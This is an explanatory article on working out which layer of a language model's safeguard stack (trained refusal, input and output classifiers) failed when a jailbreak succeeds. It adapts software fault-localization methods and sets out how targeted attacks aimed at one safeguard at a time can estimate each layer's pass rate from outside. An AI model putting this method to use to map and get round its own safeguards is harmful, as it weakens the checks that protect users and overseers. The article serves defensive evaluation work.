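# Localizing which safeguard failed in black-box AI systems

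## Layered safeguards and the question of which one failed

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually protect each model with several safeguards, which are components meant to stop harmful output. The model itself is one, because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that check what users send or what the model writes back. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite all of these safeguards. When a jailbreak works, people outside the company learn that the safeguards as a whole failed, but not which one was at fault.

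Software engineers face a similar problem, called fault localization, when they look for the part of a program that caused a wrong result. They often use test results to rank the parts by how likely they are to be at fault. They also use mutation testing, in which they deliberately introduce many small faults into a program and count how many their tests detect. Whether either technique carries over to a language model's safeguards depends on how much a tester can learn from inputs and outputs alone.

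### Trained refusal and guardrails

Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, some of it harmful. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, point out that safety training suppresses what the model learned from harmful text without removing it, which is why jailbreaks are possible. They describe two ways of training a model to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, the model learns by criticizing its own answers against a written set of principles. Both methods build refusal into the model itself, and the refusal normally reaches the user as ordinary text.

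A guardrail is a safeguard outside the model, usually a classifier that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a guardrail assesses a piece of text and returns either "allow" or "block", and on "block" the system replaces the answer with a stock apology. An input guardrail checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output guardrail checks the response before it reaches the user. Some output guardrails wait for the complete response, while others check it as the model writes and cut it short. Others have the model retry until it produces an acceptable response, so the user may receive a harmless answer and never learn that a guardrail rejected an earlier draft.

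The safeguards of one system form a stack. The usual reason for stacking them is that one detector may catch an attack that another misses, which helps only to the extent that the detectors miss different things (Alotaibi and Ahmed, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach, traditionally called defense in depth, for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during each interaction and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same layers for its Astra model: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Offline detection works after the answer has gone out, so it can get an abuser's account closed but cannot stop the individual response. The discussion below therefore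 leaves it out.

### Measuring a stack from outside

A tester with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Most attackers and most researchers who study commercial systems have the same limited view. Providers keep the details of their defenses proprietary, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju note, so the tester may not know how many safeguards there are or in what order they run.

The standard measure from outside the system is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in a breach. A breach occurs when every safeguard lets a harmful request through and the system answers it harmfully. A block occurs when at least one safeguard stops the request. The attack success rate depends on both the system and the attacks, so it can change a lot when only the attacks change. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*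 (2026), 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a layered defense, while 45.0% succeeded against the same defense when an adaptive attacker revised them in response to it.

The corresponding measure for a single safeguard is its pass rate, the share of the attacks reaching it that it lets through. Counting only the attacks that reach it matters when safeguards run one after another. For example, a tester might send 100 attacks to a system that has an input filter, then the model's own refusal, then an output filter.

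| Safeguard | Attacks reaching it | Stopped | Let through | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Model's own refusal | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Output filter | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0.80 |

The attack success rate is the product of the three pass rates, 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12 breaches in 100 attempts. Only someone who can see inside the system can fill in the table. If every block looks the same from outside, a black-box tester sees only the totals, 88 blocks and 12 breaches.

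A pass rate measured in place describes a safeguard in its position in the stack, and moving or removing a neighbor can change it. The last column therefore doesn't show that the input filter is the best safeguard and the output filter the worst. The output filter received only the 15 attacks that had already got past two other safeguards, and those may well be the hardest of the hundred. The model might have refused nearly all of the 80 requests that never reached it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that some safeguards alter the prompt, for instance by adding text in front of it, so later ones do not work on the attacker's original words.

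### Three questions in one

"Which safeguard failed?" combines three questions: which safeguard stopped a blocked request, which safeguards let a breach through, and which safeguard should have stopped the breach.

The system's logs record which safeguard stopped each blocked request. In the example, the input filter stopped 80, the model 5 and the output filter 3. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers who run their own guardrail can tell which safeguard stopped a request without extra work, because they know the fixed string the guardrail returns as its block message. An attacker probing the same system from outside does not know the string, and the paper treats working out which safeguard acted without it as a separate research problem.

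A perfect record of which safeguard stopped each request doesn't show how much each safeguard was needed. Suppose the operator of the example system switches off the input filter, which stopped 80 requests. The number of breaches would stay at 12 if the later safeguards stopped all 80, but would rise to 92 if they stopped none.

By definition, every breach gets past all the safeguards. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the attacker has got past both the model's own safety training and the guardrail. Each of the 12 breaches in the example passed the input filter, the model and the output filter, so each safeguard has 12 failures. This count is correct, but it doesn't help identify which safeguard is at fault.

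People usually want to know which safeguard should have stopped a breach, but test results can't settle that unless someone has specified what each safeguard is for. Suppose one of the 12 breaches began with an innocent-looking question whose answer contained dangerous instructions. If the operator built the input filter to catch prompts that openly ask for harm, the filter worked as intended and the fault lies further down the stack. If another breach began with an open request for something dangerous, all three safeguards should have stopped it and all three failed. If a third concerned a subject that nobody assigned to any safeguard, the fault is in the design of the stack.

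Anthropic has published an unusually detailed statement of this kind for one set of guardrails. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups and gave the intended treatment of each:

- Its classifiers should block every request for prohibited uses such as ransomware.
- They should also block high-risk work that has legitimate uses, such as penetration testing, until the company has better ways of telling who is asking.
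- They should allow many low-risk requests while still stopping a large fraction out of caution.
- They should leave benign work alone, although some false alarms will occur.

The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber element. If Fable 5 wrote a fraudulent letter, the classifiers would not have failed by letting it through, and the next step would be to examine whatever other safeguards Anthropic had assigned to fraud. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change over time, so a finding about which safeguard failed needs to specify the date of the incident.

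Two disputes in June 2026 were about which safeguard had failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one of them. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives and said that the model was free of its restrictions. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and that the strongest protections are classifiers that run separately. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

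Neither the model nor the classifiers stopped the material in the answers that did come from Fable 5. Anthropic's defense was, in effect, that the classifiers were not required to stop it. That may be right, but the screenshots could not show whether it was, and the detailed list of what the cyber classifiers are for came out only in July.

The other dispute, which had larger consequences, began when Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic again based its argument on the purpose of the safeguard. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it said the reported behavior fell inside that margin, noting that several weaker models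 could find the same vulnerabilities. On this account, a classifier missed something it was set to block, but the miss did not matter much. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the classifier was supposed to block everything in the margin or only the dangerous requests beyond it.

### Who needs the answer, and what they can see

A developer deciding what to repair has the logs and can test each safeguard separately. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as progress in the model layer specifically.

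In the three-safeguard example, halving any one of the pass rates, with the other two unchanged, cuts the breaches from 12 to 6. The worst pass rate is therefore a poor guide to which safeguard to repair. The sensible choice is whichever halving is least burdensome, counting the legitimate users whom a stricter safeguard turns away. Anthropic answered the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The model had gone along with the technique too, so retraining it was presumably another option. A developer's decision to fix the classifier is weak evidence that the classifier was at fault, because it may only have been the part that could be changed in two weeks.

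For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for each. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. These results describe each model's safeguards as a whole. That may be enough for a buyer comparing systems, but an outside evaluator who wants to tell a developer what to strengthen needs to know which safeguard failed at low cost.

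A customer who has bought a guardrail, put it in front of a model, and wants to know what it achieves can at least count how often it blocks something. The published figures that led to the purchase are less useful, because they commonly include the model's own refusals in the guardrail's results.

Evaluators and customers can learn only as much about a block as the provider's label reveals. When Microsoft's Azure service blocks a prompt or a response, it returns an error naming the category of harm that triggered the filter. OpenAI returns the error code cyber_policy for some suspicious requests from developers, while its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users only that an automated check may delay or withhold the answer. Most of these labels identify a subject, so a tester may know that a safeguard flagged cybersecurity content without knowing whether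 it flagged the prompt or the response.

Anthropic's labels go further, but they may still not show whether a classifier or the model refused. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, lists three forms: a classifier block arrives with the stop reason "refusal", a failed input check arrives as an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. An outsider could then easily tell a guardrail's refusal from the model's. But according to an Anthropic billing guide, classifier blocks and model refusals both arrive as "refusal", and the named category shows which classifier acted. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the category is empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas. If the billing guide is right, a refusal with an empty category could have come from either a classifier or the model.

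Switching between models can also mislead testers. When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, with a notice and a label on the answer, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. A tester who overlooks the label will record a breach of Fable when the classifier actually blocked the request and another model answered it. The same classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the tester didn't type can trigger a block.

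All of this information is about blocks. In Anthropic's interface, the explanation field is empty unless the response ended in a refusal. A tester examining one of the 12 breaches therefore has the prompt and the harmful answer, but no record of which checks ran or how close any came to stopping it.

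## Software fault localization applied to a chain of safeguards

The operator of a system, unlike an outside tester, has a record of which checks ran before a breach. Spectrum-based fault localization, the most widely studied way of finding the faulty part of a program, starts from such a record. Mutation-based localization goes further by changing parts of the program to see which changes affect the result. A newer method, based on a theory of causation, is meant to measure how responsible each part was. All three have the same difficulty with a chain of safeguards, because a breach has to get past every safeguard, so every one is involved in every failure.

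The calculations below on the three-safeguard example are original illustrations and come from no published study.

### Ranking components by the tests that ran them

A spectrum is a record of which components ran in each test, set beside whether the test failed. A component looks suspicious if failing tests usually run it and passing tests usually don't. Researchers have proposed many formulas for turning this idea into a score. One of the best known is the Ochiai coefficient, which Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2006) borrowed from molecular biology:

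score = failing tests that ran the component ÷ √(all failing tests × all tests that ran the component)

The score is 1 for a component that ran in every failing test and no passing test, and 0 for one that ran in no failing test.

*On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2007) gives the example of a program that should sort fractions but swaps only the numerators when it exchanges two of them. The program has five blocks of code and was run on six inputs, one of which gave a wrong result. The block that does the swapping ran in three tests, including the failing one, so it scores 1 ÷ √(1 × 3) = 0.58. The opening block ran in all six and scores about 0.4. The faulty block correctly ranks first, but the failing test ran all five blocks, so the ranking depended only on how few passing tests ran each block.

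A larger benchmark consisted of 120 faulty versions of seven small programs, with faults that people had planted deliberately. Ochiai did at least as well on it as the rival formulas, and a programmer following its ranking could skip about 80% of the code on average.

In the example stack, each of the 12 breaches went through all three safeguards, just as the failing sort ran all five blocks, so the formula simplifies to √(breaches ÷ attacks reaching the safeguard). The table gives the scores for that stack and for a second stack with different pass rates but the same 12 breaches.

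| Safeguard | First stack: pass rate | Attacks reaching it | Ochiai score | Second stack: pass rate | Attacks reaching it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.20 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.35 |
| Model's own refusal | 0.75 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 80 | 0.39 |
| Output filter | 0.80 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.71 |

The first set of scores looks sensible because the output filter has both the highest pass rate and the highest score. In the second stack, the input filter is the weakest safeguard, letting through 80% of what it receives, but it has the lowest score, and the output filter again has the highest.

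The last safeguard always gets the highest score, because the score is highest for the safeguard that receives the fewest attacks, and the number of attacks never increases along the chain. If the safeguard before it stops nothing, the two tie. A safeguard's score is the square root of the product of its own pass rate and the pass rates of all the safeguards after it. The last safeguard has none after it to lower its score, so the ranking reflects position rather than quality.

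Switching to another common formula doesn't help, because when every component ran in every failing test, these formulas all rank components by how few passing tests ran them. For example, Tarantula, an older score that compares the share of failing tests that ran a component with the share of passing tests that did, gives 0.50, 0.92 and 0.97 for the first stack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving Fault-localization Accuracy by Referencing Debugging History to Alleviate Structure Bias* that a program's structure can influence spectrum-based results. A chain of safeguards is an extreme case because its structure determines the whole ranking.

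The operator might record whether each safeguard returned a safe verdict instead of whether it ran. When the safeguards run in sequence, the first stack then has 20, 15 and 12 safe verdicts, and the scores become 0.77, 0.89 and 1.00. The last safeguard always scores 1, because any attack it judges safe is by definition a breach.

Alternatively, the operator could run all 100 attacks through each safeguard separately. The output filter needs a response to read, so another model would have to answer the attacks that the system's own model refuses. Suppose the safeguards judge 20, 75 and 80 of the attacks safe, respectively, and 12 attacks pass all three. The scores are now 0.77, 0.40 and 0.39, so the strictest safeguard looks the most suspect. With the second stack's pass rates, the scores are 0.39, 0.63 and 0.49, and the strictest safeguard, this time the model, again scores highest.

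A strict safeguard seldom returns a safe verdict, so a large share of its few safe verdicts coincide with breaches. This correlation does not justify repairing the strict safeguard. An operator who has records of these verdicts can read the pass rates directly from them and does not need the fault localization scores.

### Changing a component to see what it repairs

In mutation-based localization, the tester makes mutants, which are copies of the system with one deliberate change each, and reruns the tests on them. The mutants help to find a fault that the tests have already exposed, whereas ordinary mutation testing uses them to judge the tests.

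Moon, Kim and colleagues, in *Ask the Mutants*, base their method, MUSE, on two conjectures. Changing a faulty statement is more likely to make failing tests pass than changing a correct one is. Changing a correct statement is more likely to make passing tests fail. Each mutant therefore gets a score with two terms:

score = share of failing tests that now pass − α × share of passing tests that now fail

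A statement's score is the average over its mutants. Breaking a program is easier than repairing it, so the weight α scales down the second term so that the two terms balance across the whole program.

The worked example for MUSE is a function that should store the larger of two numbers but reverses the sign of the first. Two of five tests fail. One of the mutants happens to restore the correct line, which makes both failing tests pass. MUSE gives the faulty line a suspiciousness score of 0.46 and the next line 0.09, whereas Ochiai ranks the faulty line fifth out of six.

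Papadakis and Le Traon's *Metallaxis-FL* introduced Metallaxis, which keeps the Ochiai formula but counts the tests that detect a mutant instead of the tests that run a component. A test detects a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's, even if both outputs are wrong. The reasoning is that two faults in the same statement tend to affect the same tests, so a mutant that only the failing tests detect is probably close to the unknown fault. Each statement gets the score of its most suspicious mutant.

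A mutant that blocks everything makes both methods useless unless the tester guards against it. If the operator replaces the input filter, the model or the output filter with such a mutant, all 12 breaches become blocks. The other 88 attacks stay blocked, so no passing test fails. Metallaxis therefore gives all three safeguards the maximum score of 1, and the first term of the MUSE score is also 1 for each.

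Programs have a milder version of the problem. In *FLIMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study "interference mutants", changes to sound code that alter the results of failing tests and so make the sound code look faulty. They trained language models to recognize these mutants and lowered the code's suspiciousness scores accordingly. Their method ranked the faulty code first for 96 of 395 real faults, while the methods they compared it with averaged 52.

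For safeguards, the tester can fix this by including harmless requests among the tests. Suppose the tester adds 100 and the original system answers them all. The passing tests now number 188, with 88 blocked attacks and 100 answered requests. A component that blocks everything makes the 100 answered requests fail, so its Metallaxis score falls from 1 to 0.33 and its MUSE score is 0. Blocking everything no longer looks like a repair, although the three safeguards are still tied.

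Separating them requires smaller changes, such as making one safeguard at a time somewhat stricter. The counts of repaired breaches and refused requests in the next table are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

| Safeguard made stricter | Breaches repaired, of 12 | Harmless requests newly refused, of 100 | Metallaxis score | MUSE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 3 | 20 | 0.18 | −0.51 |
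| Model's own refusal | 6 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Output filter | 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Together the three mutants repair 15 breaches and spoil 33 answers, so MUSE counts each spoiled answer as 15 ÷ 33, or about 0.45, of a repair. Making the model stricter repairs as many breaches as making the output filter stricter, but the stricter output filter turns away fewer legitimate users, so the output filter ranks first under both formulas.

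This result helps a developer decide what to repair, and Ochiai could not have produced it. It identifies the safeguard that can be tightened with the least downside, which may not be the one that should have stopped the attack. The result also depends on how far the tester tightened each safeguard, so a fair comparison would try several settings.

These formulas are much less useful to a tester who only switches safeguards off. Removing a safeguard will rarely turn a breach into a block, so the first term of the MUSE score stays at or near zero. MUSE also discards mutants that change no test result, and gives the lowest possible score to a statement with no mutants left. A pass-through safeguard, one that changes nothing on the inputs tested, would therefore rank as the least suspicious part of the stack. Switching safeguards off is a good way to learn how much the system depends on each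 one, but not to find where a breach should have stopped.

### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, argue that both older families rank code by its association with failures when the programmer wants to know the cause. They list three situations that association handles badly:

- Over-determination: several faults are each sufficient to produce the failure.
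- Pre-emption: one fault produces the failure before another gets the chance.
- Masking: something later in the program hides or corrects the effect of a fault.

Their alternative uses the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event, not what usually causes such events. In its simple form, a cause is a minimal set of components that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. A component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does.

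Changing any one safeguard's verdict from "allow" to "block" would have prevented the breach, so each safeguard is a but-for cause. The smallest set has one member in each case, so all three safeguards have a responsibility of 1. This result is correct under the theory, but it does not identify which safeguard to repair.

Unlike a breach, a block can be over-determined. Suppose the input filter and the output filter would each have stopped a certain request. If only one verdict is overturned, the other filter still blocks the request, so neither filter is a but-for cause of the block. The request gets through only if both verdicts change, so each filter has a responsibility of 1/2. Over-determination can mislead a developer who tests safeguards by removing them one at a time. The developer could conclude from separate tests that neither filter is needed, and cause a breach by removing both.

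Chains also produce pre-emption. If the input filter blocks the request, the output filter never runs. The full theory can account for this by letting the analyst hold part of what actually happened fixed while changing something else. If the analyst holds the output filter inactive, as it actually was, the input filter's verdict decides the outcome. The output filter then has a responsibility of 0, and the input filter has a responsibility of 1/2 because the calculation involves one change and one fixed condition.

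The two calculations give the output filter different shares for the same block. The equal split shows which safeguards could have stopped the request, and the unequal split shows which one did. Navaratnarajah and colleagues use the simpler model, in which all components are independent, and acknowledge that real programs are probably more complicated. When safeguards run in a fixed order, an analyst has to choose between the two calculations.

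The example also shows masking. The input filter missed 20 attacks, and later safeguards caught 8 of them. If all blocks look alike, an outsider can't distinguish those 8 misses from the 80 attacks the input filter stopped.

Computing responsibility exactly is impractical for a large program, because the number of possible sets doubles with every component. A stack of three safeguards has only eight combinations of on and off, so an operator could test them all. For programs, Navaratnarajah and colleagues built a tool called SoftRex that works from a sample of mutants and adjusts the responsibility scores in three ways:

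- It gives at most half credit to a change that alters a failure without repairing it.
- It multiplies the score by the share of originally passing tests that still pass.
- It reduces the score for large changes, which may remove a failure only by removing the code path that led to it.

The second adjustment, like the harmless requests in the MUSE calculation, penalizes a safeguard that blocks everything. Such a safeguard would keep 88 of the 188 passing tests, and its score would fall to 0.47. If the tests contained only attacks, its score would not fall.

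The researchers tested SoftRex on 827 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java programs. When every method scored the same mutants, SoftRex ranked the faulty code first for 103 bugs, compared with 89 for BLMu, the best earlier formula. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the faulty code, was 0.349 for SoftRex and about 0.30 for BLMu. BLMu had a slightly better average position, 45.6 compared with 48.1 for SoftRex.

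Responsibility alone ranked the faulty code first for only 50 bugs, fewer than several older formulas did. Adding the penalty for broken tests raised this to 75, and using instead a discount for changes in the code's meaning raised it to 93. According to the paper, this is because the unadjusted method often gives many statements exactly the same score. The three-way tie on every breach is the same weakness, and in both settings side effects and the size of the change break the tie.

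### What each method requires

The methods need different kinds of access, and only one of the requirements is within reach of a black-box tester.

| Method | Record of what ran | Power to change components | Pass or fail verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | Needed for every test | Not needed | Needed for every test |
| Mutation-based (Metallaxis, MUSE) | Used to choose which parts to change | Needed | Needed for every test on every mutant |
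| Causality-based (SoftRex) | Used to choose which parts to change | Needed, sometimes for several parts at once | Needed for every test on every mutant |

An operator can meet all three requirements. A customer who has put a purchased guardrail in front of somebody else's model can change only the guardrail. The black-box tester has only the verdicts, and working out what can be inferred from them about pass rates is a statistical problem that these methods were not designed for.

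The term "black-box" can be misleading in this literature. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (Saboor Yaraghi, Gharachorlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no access to the source code of the system under test. But the method looks for faults in the test script, using that script and the log of a failed run. Someone probing a commercial chatbot has no equivalent log, and the faulty component is on the provider's side.

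Even the verdict on whether a test passed or failed is less reliable for safeguards than for ordinary programs. Anyone can check whether a program sorted a list correctly, but whether an answer is harmful is a judgment. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently on different attempts, while a sorting program gives the same result each time. Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues note that fault localization usually relies on repeated runs, which become impractical when failures are intermittent.

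If each of the 12 attacks that became breaches works half the time, rerunning them on an unchanged system would "repair" about 6 by chance, as many as the best mutants in the table above. A tester would need to repeat every attack many times on every mutant to tell a real repair from luck. Metallaxis is especially vulnerable to this randomness if the tester compares the full text of the answers, because almost any rerun will produce different wording. Recording only "breach" or "block" avoids that problem but discards the extra detail that Metallaxis was designed to use.

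### Accuracy on real and artificial faults

Most of the early evidence for these methods came from artificial faults, which researchers planted by hand or generated as mutants. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016) objected that mutation-based methods had been tested only on simple, hand-planted faults, and compared two such methods, Metallaxis and MUSE, on real faults. Papadakis and Le Traon had created Metallaxis.

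Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*. They applied seven methods to 310 real faults and to 2,995 artificial faults derived from them, using the same programs and tests for both. The table shows the average share of a program's statements that a programmer following each method's ranking would read before reaching the fault, so lower is better.

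| Method | Family | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Mutation-based | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| Ochiai | Spectrum-based | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | Spectrum-based | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | Mutation-based | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis was the best of the seven on artificial faults and second to last on real ones. When retested on real faults, ten comparisons from earlier papers, such as the finding that Metallaxis beats Ochiai, all either reversed or became statistically insignificant. Metallaxis did have the best typical placing on real faults, but a few very bad misses made its mean much worse.

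Pearson and colleagues attribute the difference to how mutants work. Many artificial faults can be undone by a second small change. For example, if a tool creates a fault by turning a plus sign into a minus, another mutant can turn it back. MUSE gives such repairs heavy weight, but almost no real fault can be reversed in one step. About 10% of the real faults also involved statements that the mutation tool could not change, and those statements went to the bottom of the ranking. About 30% of real bug fixes add new code, so the faulty program contains no wrong line to find.

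Each of these problems has a counterpart in a stack of safeguards. The easiest fault to plant is a disabled filter, and switching the filter back on fully reverses it. A real failure is more likely to be a gap in a filter that otherwise works. A customer can't change a provider's guardrail. If no safeguard was assigned to cover a subject, the fault is an omission, and ranking the existing safeguards can't reveal it. A method that reliably finds disabled filters may therefore do much worse on the breaches that people want explained.

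Later studies support the caution about mutation-based methods but do not rule them out. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023) tested seven methods on 135 real faults from 13 projects. Spectrum-based methods were the most accurate. Mutation-based methods came second but took much more computing time. Combining methods improved accuracy. Computing time matters less for a stack with three parts than for a program with thousands of statements, although repeated runs would offset some of that advantage.

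Researchers have also begun to localize faults in systems built from language models. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies spectrum analysis to groups of AI agents that work together. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) points out that a small mistake by one component in such a group can spread through later steps.

The closest published parallel to a chain of safeguards is a retrieval pipeline, which searches a set of documents and passes the relevant passages to a language model to answer a question. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 ordinary runs of five such pipelines. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still produced a correct answer, so masking was common. Among the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a faulty stage before the final one, and a ranking that always put the final stage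 at the top would have missed those earlier faults.

Naveed and colleagues locate faults without correlation. Their tool, RAGLog, reconstructs each stage's input and output from logs and assesses whether the output was right for that input. They tested it on naturally occurring faults and on faults they injected into a single stage of a running pipeline. They also gave the same logs to two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged stages that were faulty with the share of faulty stages that were flagged.

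| Tool | Natural faults | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Codex | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The three tools perform similarly on injected faults. All three do worse on natural faults, where the coding agents miss more than half of the faulty stages. An evaluation with injected faults alone would have made a general-purpose agent look almost as good as the specialized tool.

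## What outcomes alone can reveal about hidden safeguards

A black-box tester can count how many attacks were blocked and how many ended in a breach. Those counts can show how well each safeguard works only if each safeguard's effectiveness is identifiable, meaning that an unlimited supply of the available observations would fix it at one value. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, start from the definition that most statisticians accept, under which a model's parameters are identifiable if no two different settings of them produce the same distribution of data. No amount of data can distinguish two settings that produce the same distribution.

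The calculations on the three-safeguard example are again original illustrations.

### One success rate, many possible stacks

The usual argument for layering treats the attack success rate as a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which complains that "nobody says what a layer is worth", gives the formula and its condition: the miss rates of the layers multiply if the layers fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, begins with the same formula. For three safeguards with pass rates p₁, p₂ and p₃:

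attack success rate = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

For pass rates measured in place, this is arithmetic and needs no assumption. Independence matters when the tester wants to predict the effect of a change. It means each safeguard lets through the same share of attacks whatever the others do. The output filter would then still have a pass rate of 0.80 if it received all 100 attacks instead of the 15 that reached it.

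The original stack and the alternative stack from the Ochiai comparison both have a success rate of 0.12, although the pass rates are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.80 in the original and 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50 in the alternative. A tester who knows only the success rate cannot tell the two stacks apart, even though the input filter is the strictest safeguard in the original and the most lenient in the alternative. A stack with one filter that has a pass rate of 0.12 and two safeguards that stop nothing would also have the same success rate.

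Sending more attacks of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the product but doesn't help tell the two stacks apart, because both still fit it perfectly. With 12 breaches in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 20%. With 1,200 in 10,000, it runs from 11.4% to 12.7%.

The three pass rates multiply to the success rate of 0.12, so none can be below 0.12, because the other two cannot exceed 1. At least one must be about 0.49 or lower, since three higher rates would multiply to more than 0.12, but the tester can't tell which one from the success rate alone.

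### Targeted attacks as simulated removals

An operator could distinguish the two stacks by switching off one safeguard at a time, as mutation testing would. An outsider can't switch anything off, but a targeted attack might have the same effect. A perfect targeted attack always gets past its target and leaves the other pass rates unchanged, so the success rate rises to what it would be without that safeguard. Dividing the ordinary success rate by the new one gives the target's pass rate.

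| Attacks | Success, original stack | Estimated pass rate | Success, alternative stack | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | | 0.12 | |
| Aimed at the input filter | 0.60 | 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.80 |
| Aimed at the model's refusal | 0.16 | 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Aimed at the output filter | 0.15 | 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.50 |

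All six estimates are correct, and the tester obtained them from outcomes alone. The tester has four success rates for three unknown pass rates, and can use the extra measurement for a product check, in which the three estimates multiplied together should equal the ordinary success rate. In the original stack they do, since 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.12.

The estimates are noisier than the success rates they are calculated from. With 100 attacks of each kind, the 95% interval for the output filter's pass rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the data are compatible with both a fairly strict filter and one that stops nothing. Testing 10,000 of each kind narrows the interval to between 0.75 and 0.86.

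### When a targeted attack falls short or spills over

A real attack may defeat more than the safeguard it targets. Suppose the attack on the output filter also defeats the model's refusal. Only the input filter can then stop anything, so the success rate is 0.20 and the estimate for the output filter is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60 instead of 0.80. The filter looks stricter than it is because the calculation attributes the model's refusals to it. This error can occur in tests whose targeted attacks combine several techniques, as some of Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's do.

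An attack can also defeat its target only some of the time. Suppose the attack on the input filter raises that filter's pass rate from 0.20 to 0.60 rather than to 1. The success rate is then 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.36, and the estimate is 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 0.33 instead of 0.20. In general, the estimate equals the true pass rate divided by the pass rate under attack, so a weak attack makes its target look more lenient than it is.

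If the filter resists the attack completely, the success rate stays at 0.12 and the estimate is 1. A filter that stops nothing would give the same result, so an outsider who sees no change can't tell which kind of filter the system has.

A safeguard may also fail to stop anything because it never received the harmful material. Zhang and colleagues could tell this had happened with two guardrails they ran themselves, which accept only text and so never received the images in the tests. They make no such claim about a guardrail on someone else's server, which a customer cannot inspect.

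If only one of these errors is possible, the estimate still gives a limit. If there were no spillover, 0.33 would be an upper limit on the input filter's pass rate. If the attack were certain to defeat its target, 0.60 would be a lower limit on the output filter's pass rate. When both errors are possible, the estimate could be too high or too low. A disguise that gets past one safeguard might also make another more likely to block the attack, which would lower the success rate and raise the estimate.

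The product check can catch some of these errors. With the spillover, the estimates multiply to 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.09, which is too low, and with the weak attack they multiply to 0.33 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.20, which is too high. But the check needs a lot of data. With 1,000 attacks of each kind, chance variation would hide the gap between 0.09 and 0.12 more often than not.

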